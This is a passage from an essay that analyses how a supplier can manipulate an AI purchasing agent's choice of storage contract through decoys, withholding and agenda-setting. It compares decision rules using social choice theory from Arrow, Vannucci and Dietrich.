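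Someone who doesn't want to commit to a weight could have the agent draw one at random before it sees the menu and use that weight for the whole purchase. If all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the agent picks X from {X, Y} about 54.5% of the time. Adding Y′ lowers this by less than 0.1 percentage points, because the agent picks Y′ at almost exactly the weights at which it would have picked Y. Extreme options are more of a problem. Adding E cuts X's chance to 42.9% and Y's to zero, since no weight puts Y first when both X and E are available.

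### Asking a person

The agent could instead leave its preferences incomplete and hand the undominated contracts to a person. This solves the problem if the person can rank them. Otherwise, the supplier can influence the person's choice in the same ways, through a menu that the agent now presents.

The experiments with people suggest that the agent should leave out dominated contracts and avoid filling in a default. Decoys seem to work best on people reading short tables of numbers. Even with both precautions, E can still make Y look like a sensible compromise, and a supplier that sends 98 near-copies would leave the person with a hundred contracts to read. If the person puts off the decision, the company is left with S.

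It may be safer to ask for the missing judgment before showing any contracts. If the person thinks the probability of slow growth is above 5/11, X is better on average, and otherwise Y is at least as good. The menu can't affect the person's answer, because they haven't seen it yet. The question is harder to answer when the models represent values, such as speed and safety, because people may not know how much of one they would trade for the other until they see real options. The buyer should also write the question, since the choice of question can favour a product.

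### Finding what the supplier left out

None of these designs can recover a contract that the supplier never showed. With a weight of 0.4, the agent would buy E from the original five contracts. If the supplier withholds E, the agent buys Y, and if the supplier also withholds Y, the agent buys X.

An agent can get around a supplier's omissions by searching for its own options. If the supplier offers only X and D, finding Y in another catalogue is enough to rule out D. But searching takes time, and the marketplace or search engine that returns the results becomes another supplier that controls what the agent sees and in what order. Using several independent sources helps because a supplier would have to keep Y out of all of them, but it doesn't help an agent that looks at only the first few results.

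The company could also have someone with no stake in the sale, such as a broker on a flat fee, put the menu together. The broker would have no motive to withhold good contracts but might still miss some, and sellers could still hold back their own.

*Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 1998) studies this last possibility in elections where candidates decide whether to run. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. They vote first between a and b, and then between the winner and c. If they look ahead, b wins, because the first voter knows that a would lose to c and so supports b. If c withdraws, a beats b, so a company that sold both a and c would gain by withdrawing c.

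Dutta and colleagues prove that this problem is general when there are at least three potential candidates. Suppose a procedure handles every combination of strict rankings and elects any candidate whom all the voters rank first. Then either some losing candidate can change the result by withdrawing, or a single voter always determines it. An agent whose models are the voters could therefore avoid the problem only by following one model.

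The theorem assumes that the procedure uses only the voters' rankings of the candidates who run. It doesn't apply to an agent that averages scores with a fixed weight, because that agent also uses the size of the differences between scores. Clone-proof rules offer more limited protection. Berker and colleagues show that under these rules, if candidates' preferences about who wins follow the clone structure, running is always a candidate's best strategy. A seller whose contracts are all exact clones therefore has no reason to withhold any, provided it doesn't mind which one the agent buys.

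### How the rules compare

The table shows how each move affects the choice between X and Y when both are already on offer. The agent may also buy the added contract if the agent's rule favours that contract. The two acceptance rules start from S, and the other rules apply to the whole menu at once.

| Rule | Dominated decoy | Extreme option | Near-copy | Withholding | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
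| Partially dominant choice; Lombardi's rule | breaks the tie | no effect | no effect | works | no effect |
| Fallback bargaining | breaks the tie | breaks the tie | breaks the tie | works | no effect |
| Range rescaling | breaks the tie | breaks the tie | breaks the tie | works | no effect |
| Minimax regret | no effect | reverses the choice | no effect | works | no effect |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | no effect | reverses the choice | no effect | works | no effect |
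| Equal chances for undominated options | no effect | shifts the odds | shifts the odds | works | no effect |
| Random weight, drawn in advance | no effect | shifts the odds | almost no effect | works | no effect |
| Maximin; Nash | no effect | no effect | no effect | works | no effect |
| Completion fixed in advance | no effect | no effect | no effect | works | no effect |
| Strict acceptance | blocks X if first | blocks both if first | blocks both if first | works | reverses the choice |
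| Permissive acceptance with memory | no effect | replaces both if last | replaces both if last | works | reverses the choice |

Deleting dominated contracts would stop decoys from affecting any rule applied to the whole menu. Maximin does as well as a fixed completion, and so does the Nash rule as long as the default stays the same. Every rule is vulnerable to withholding.

### Arrow's argument for independence

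Kenneth Arrow proposed a general safeguard in 1951, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. According to Vannucci, Arrow's main argument for it was that it prevents agenda manipulation. If opinions about D and E don't affect how a group ranks X against Y, nobody can change that ranking by adding D or E to the agenda.

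Arrow illustrated the independence condition with a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He argued that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that the example doesn't quite fit, because the death changes the set of available candidates and leaves the voters' preferences the same, whereas independence compares two sets of preferences over the same candidates.

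Arrow later added that nobody can observe preferences for options that aren't available. Gerry Mackie objects that the condition excludes much more than preferences for unavailable options. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would rule out using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot.

Dominance satisfies independence, since whether Y dominates X depends only on the scores of X and Y. But if the agent also respects unanimity and wants a complete ranking built from its models' rankings, Arrow's theorem implies that one model is a dictator. *Arrovian juntas* notes that this conclusion depends on completeness, but an agent with incomplete preferences still needs some way to choose when its models disagree.

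### Ranking options before anyone offers them

Vannucci argues that a group can prevent manipulation of an agenda's content without independence by collecting preferences over every admissible option while the agenda is being set. The group forms one ranking of all the options, and the agenda only determines which part of it the group uses. Adding an option to the agenda or removing one therefore can't change the order of the others. The proof is almost immediate and works for any method that produces a ranking.

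Fallback bargaining shows the difference this makes. Suppose the purchasing agent counts, for each contract, how many of the five original contracts it beats, whether or not those contracts are on offer.

| Contract | Beats if slow | Beats if fast | Lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent now ranks Y first, then D, then E, with X and A tied for last. It picks Y from {X, Y} whether or not D or E is on the menu. But the ranking depends on which contracts are in the catalogue. If the catalogue contained only X, Y and the starter plan G (30, 0.5), X would come first. Whoever writes the catalogue can therefore influence the agent's choice, as the supplier could before. Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure settles which options are admissible. A company would need a similar procedure, such as drawing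 up its own list of standard plans.

If the group instead sets the agenda first and collects preferences only about the options on it, Vannucci finds that independence is enough to prevent manipulation, and that a weaker form of it is necessary. But when independence is combined with minimal requirements that the method be open to different results and not respond to just one person, the only method left declares every option equal to every other, which Vannucci calls the "global stalemate".

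When the group collects all the preferences up front, there are methods that treat everyone equally and adopt any ranking that everyone shares. They also give people no reason to misreport their preferences, provided that people want the collective ranking to be close to their own in a particular sense. These methods have two drawbacks:

- They collect a lot of information that nobody uses, because people must rank options that never reach the agenda. One of the methods is also NP-hard to compute.
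- Severe disagreement can produce a stalemate, a tie that includes two options even though everyone prefers one of them to the other. Vannucci suggests treating this as a warning that the conflict needs attention.

The extra information should be a smaller problem for software, which can score contracts that nobody has offered. Stalemates are more serious. The purchasing agent might find Y tied with D, but it could resolve that stalemate by deleting dominated contracts. If it found X tied with Y, it would need a selection rule to choose between them, and the supplier might be able to influence that choice.

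### Changing the questions

A supplier may also be able to choose which questions an agent uses its models to answer. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank board that decides by majority vote. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members disagree, so the chair has the board vote on two other questions instead.

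| Question | First member | Second member | Third member | Board's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? | yes | no | no | no |
| Will the economy grow? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Does growth imply rising prices? | yes | yes | no | yes |

The board's answers to the two new questions imply that prices will rise. A storage supplier could choose questions in the same way for an agent whose models vote. The supplier's order form might ask whether the company will open new offices and whether new offices would need more storage, but not whether the company's data will grow fast.

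Dietrich distinguishes several kinds of protection against agenda manipulation. If changing the agenda can never reverse an answer the group gives directly, the method must satisfy a version of Arrow's independence, under which the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question. If changing the agenda can never reverse anything all the members accept, and the group always adopts a complete set of answers that everyone shares, the method must preserve implicit consensus. Any conclusion implied by every member's answers must then also be implied by the group's answers, even if nobody asked about it.

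Preserving implicit consensus is demanding. Dietrich shows that it is equivalent to always adopting some member's full set of answers, though not necessarily the same member's each time. It also rules out compromise. On the menu {X, Y, E}, both of the purchasing agent's models rank Y second. Fallback bargaining ranks Y first, which an agent that preserved this consensus could never do.

Dietrich proved that, for almost all agendas, independence and the preservation of implicit consensus together require a dictator. The theorem assumes that the method accepts every consistent set of answers from the members, and that the group answers every question without contradicting itself. If the group must also protect every conclusion that its answers imply, including those on which members disagree, then for any agenda with more than one question the only possible methods are dictatorships and methods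 that give the same answers whatever the members think.

The theorem has exceptions for agendas with at most two questions and for nested agendas, in which each statement implies the next, such as "data will grow by at most 10%" and "data will grow by at most 20%". On a nested agenda, a majority vote among an odd number of forecasts gives the same answers as the median forecast, so it satisfies both conditions without a permanent dictator. A developer could use majority voting if the agent's models differed only in their forecast of a single number. But an agent that bought whatever was best under the median forecast would ignore how badly the contract might turn out under the others.

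An agent that is allowed to leave questions open can meet both conditions on any agenda by accepting a statement exactly when every model accepts it. It applies this test directly to each statement, including those that combine several others. The statements it accepts can't contradict one another, because each model accepts all of them, and whether it accepts a statement doesn't depend on what else the supplier asks. This is the dominance test applied to statements instead of contracts. The test doesn't settle whether X is better than Y, so an agent that has to buy one of them still needs a selection rule, and the supplier can use any move that works against that rule.
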